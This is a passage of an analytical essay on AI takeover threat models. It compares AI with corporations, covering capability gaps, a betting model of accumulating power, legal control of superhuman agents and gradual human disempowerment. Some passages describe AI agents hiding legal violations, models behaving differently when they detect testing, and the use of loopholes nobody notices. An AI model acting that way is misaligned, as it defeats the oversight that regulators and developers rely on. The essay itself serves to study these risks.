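The reply about smartness depends on how large a gap in ability one has in mind. Grace uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and a large firm qualifies at many tasks. Yudkowsky sets a higher threshold, at which an agent is *cognitively uncontainable*: people can't foresee all the strategies open to it, because it may find one that would never have occurred to them. Companies mostly fall short of this threshold, because people devise their plans. A regulator who worries about bribery, price-fixing and false accounts has already thought of most of what a dishonest board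 would try, unless the company's researchers know something that nobody else does.

A simple betting model shows why the size of the capability gap matters. Two sides compete for 100 units of resources, one unit at a time, until one side has them all. The table gives the more capable side's chance of winning everything.

| Its chance of winning each contest | If it starts with 1 unit | If it starts with 10 units |
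|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% |
| 64% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 91% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In this model, a newcomer with few resources needs a large advantage to take over, but a side that already has a tenth of everything needs only a slight one. By this reasoning, some giant company with good managers should have ended up with everything long ago. None has, so the model leaves out something important. A company's advantage tends to disappear when its best people retire or join a rival, and others combine against whoever is winning. The American government sued Standard Oil, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the company's break-up. Anyone who expects AI systems to take over by slow accumulation therefore has to explain why their advantage would last and why opposition would fail.

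Grace also doubts that the gap in ability will be as decisive as people assume. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the world because of millions of other people's discoveries. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive. So a system somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to outdo a whole society at inventing weapons. She adds that people will have AI tools of their own, and that some tasks leave little room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly.

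These doubts mostly concern a small number of moderately superhuman systems. Grace accepts that a very large quantity of AI labour could be enough to take over, and calls the amount an empirical question. In one safer future she imagined, demand was mainly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, but companies now sell agents that pursue a goal for hours.

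Grace's objection works against any argument that moves straight from "superhuman" to catastrophe. It doesn't refute an argument that assumes a very large gap, but that argument needs evidence that the gap will appear. Grace thinks the risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no good reason to call catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

Grace's parallel relies on agency, ability and how far an agent's goals reach. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her has no reason to stop and gather resources, and a company with a high discount rate has little reason to plan for control of the distant future. If firms are only partly agents, the parallel is weaker, because they don't fully fit the claim about goals. But AI systems might also be only partly agents. Grace uses the term *weak pseudo-agent* for a system that tends to bring about an outcome without looking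 for new ways to do so. Her example is a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules, without working out how to tidy better.

### What legal systems have learned from companies

Some people find hope in the history of law. Their reasoning is:

1. Corporations and governments have superhuman capabilities.
2. Courts and legislatures have kept the harm they do within limits that people can live with.
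3. The methods that worked on them will work on AI agents.
4. So the law can restrain superhuman AI.

In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt agrees that lawyers have dealt with superhuman entities for centuries, but describes their record as "mixed". They have had to ask, for example, what care to expect from a "reasonable corporation" and whether a government can have a guilty mind.

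Courts have struggled for more than a century to decide when a company has a guilty mind. Most serious crimes require intent or recklessness, and a company has no mind of its own in the ordinary sense. In 1909 the American Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates, on the ground that the intentions of its employees counted as the railway's. English courts required a guilty person near the top of the company, which is why the prosecution of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*'s operator for manslaughter collapsed in 1990. Parliament changed the law in 2007, twenty years after the ferry sank, and a jury can now convict a company of manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its activities was a large part of a gross failure of care.

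This history gives some reason for hope, because it shows that lawmakers can devise new tests for a new kind of actor, though slowly. But both solutions rely on people inside the company. An AI agent has no employees whose intentions a court could attribute to it, and no managers whose organisation of its work a court could judge. Kolt describes two options. Lawmakers could adapt the legal concepts, with a standard for the "reasonable robot" or a definition of intent for algorithms. Or developers could design AI agents not to do anything that would be illegal if a human did it. New laws on advanced AI in California and New York already refer to conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

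Kolt gives several reasons to doubt that penalties would control a superhuman agent. Its developers may not want to build in penalties that could lose them business. People may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter it, since its motives may be unlike those of a person or a company. Fines also have to be larger when detection is less likely. To deter a company from a crime worth $10 million, the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed $10 million, so the fine must exceed about $33 million if that chance is 30 per cent and $1 billion if it is 1 per cent. Kolt expects very capable agents to avoid open violations and commit hidden ones, and notes that current models often recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently.

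An agent might also do serious harm without breaking any law. Kolt takes an example from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI given all the world's financial data and laws and the goal of maximizing legal profit. Schneier thinks some of the loopholes it found would be beyond human understanding, so nobody would notice it using them.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a legal system can't work through fear of punishment alone. Some people must take what he called the *internal point of view*, treating the law as a standard they ought to meet. Companies get this attitude from their staff, such as an accountant who won't sign a false return even when nobody would find out. Kolt thinks it would be very desirable to design AI agents with the same attitude, but he isn't sure that researchers can do it, or that they could tell an agent committed to the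 law from one that merely behaves lawfully.

Companies have also shaped the laws that govern them, and Kolt expects AI agents to do the same. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. An AI agent that drafts rules for online payments might write them to suit AI agents. Companies have to persuade legislators and judges who are separate from their lobbyists, whereas one AI model could help to write, interpret and enforce the same law. Kolt also warns that if AI agents are given legal rights, as some scholars propose, they could gain the power to influence the law, as corporations did once the law recognised them.

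The legal precedent depends on the ability step but provides little evidence about reach, and it requires only enough agency to respond to a fine. If groups are only partly agents, much of the restraint on companies comes from methods that work on individuals, such as prison for directors and protection for whistleblowers. Those methods would still work on the people who own and use AI systems, as long as those people can control the systems.

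### Taking the people out

The remaining conclusion puts the novelty in the absence of people, and depends least on treating firms and states as agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where they argue that people could lose influence over their own societies step by step, without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
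2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Failures spread, because wealth buys political influence, for example, and political influence brings wealth.
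6. The likely result is that people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

People could gradually lose power even if no AI system wanted it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* emphasises that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming against people.

People influence a government without trying when it depends on them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to want its citizens healthy, educated and employed. A government that needs soldiers has to keep them willing to fight. In 1918, after four years of mass war, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, about two-fifths of whom had lacked it, and to most women over 30. A state whose revenue came from automated industry and whose army consisted of machines would have less reason to make such concessions. It would also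 have no one like Harald Jäger, the East German border officer who opened a Berlin Wall crossing in 1989 without orders.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000, but workers still receive 60, so their share falls from 60 per cent to 6. They can buy about as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of spending, and of the influence that goes with it, has fallen by nine-tenths. If automated firms then bid up the price of land and energy, 60 units may no longer pay for food and heating, and the disempowerment becomes absolute.

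Alexander's 2016 blog post *Ascended Economy* describes an extreme version, in which a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business program, each time because it is profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy still grows, but nobody benefits.

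Alexander doubted part of this himself. The earliest companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to companies that sell to people, and people always seem to be the final shareholders, so a pointless economy could arise only by accident. This could happen through a closed loop, in which a steel company buys only mining robots and a robot company buys only steel, or through a long chain in which each company slightly misreads what the one before it wants. He mentions two pricing programs that raised the price of a book about fly genetics to over $20 million. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the rival's program kept just below that price, so each round raised both by about 27 per cent. The mistake was harmless because no one had to buy the book, and it ended when a person noticed.

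Organisations that need people don't always serve them, which is a difficulty for the theory. The East India Company needed Bengal's farmers for its revenue and kept collecting through the famine, and slave owners depended on the people they enslaved. Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need from them. Conversely, pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This suggests that voting and property could protect people who no longer work, if those institutions lasted. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections matter only while officials, police officers and soldiers act on the results, and that AI may take over these jobs too.

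The Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises the theory on other grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he argues that such accounts treat technology as an almost independent force that society merely follows. Kulveit and colleagues write of "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", and the feedback in their account always makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks that people would fight back. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology may open a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, strike or vote against it long before it could. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI a *social singularity*.

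This is a fair criticism of the theory as a forecast, but a weaker one of the mechanism, because Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and because the mechanism affects the opposition too. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. People who resist while most work still depends on them have the same means that workers and soldiers have used before, but if they wait until AI does most of the work, they will have to rely on votes, property rights and the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

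Of the five conclusions, this one holds up best if group agency is only partial. All it assumes about organisations is that they tend to do what pays and that some of their present restraint comes from the people in them. A company need not be one agent, have distant goals or be cleverer than a person. The conclusion even applies to markets, which are not agents. It also requires AI systems that can do most human work, and some reason to think that people will keep replacing one another with them even when they can see the consequences.
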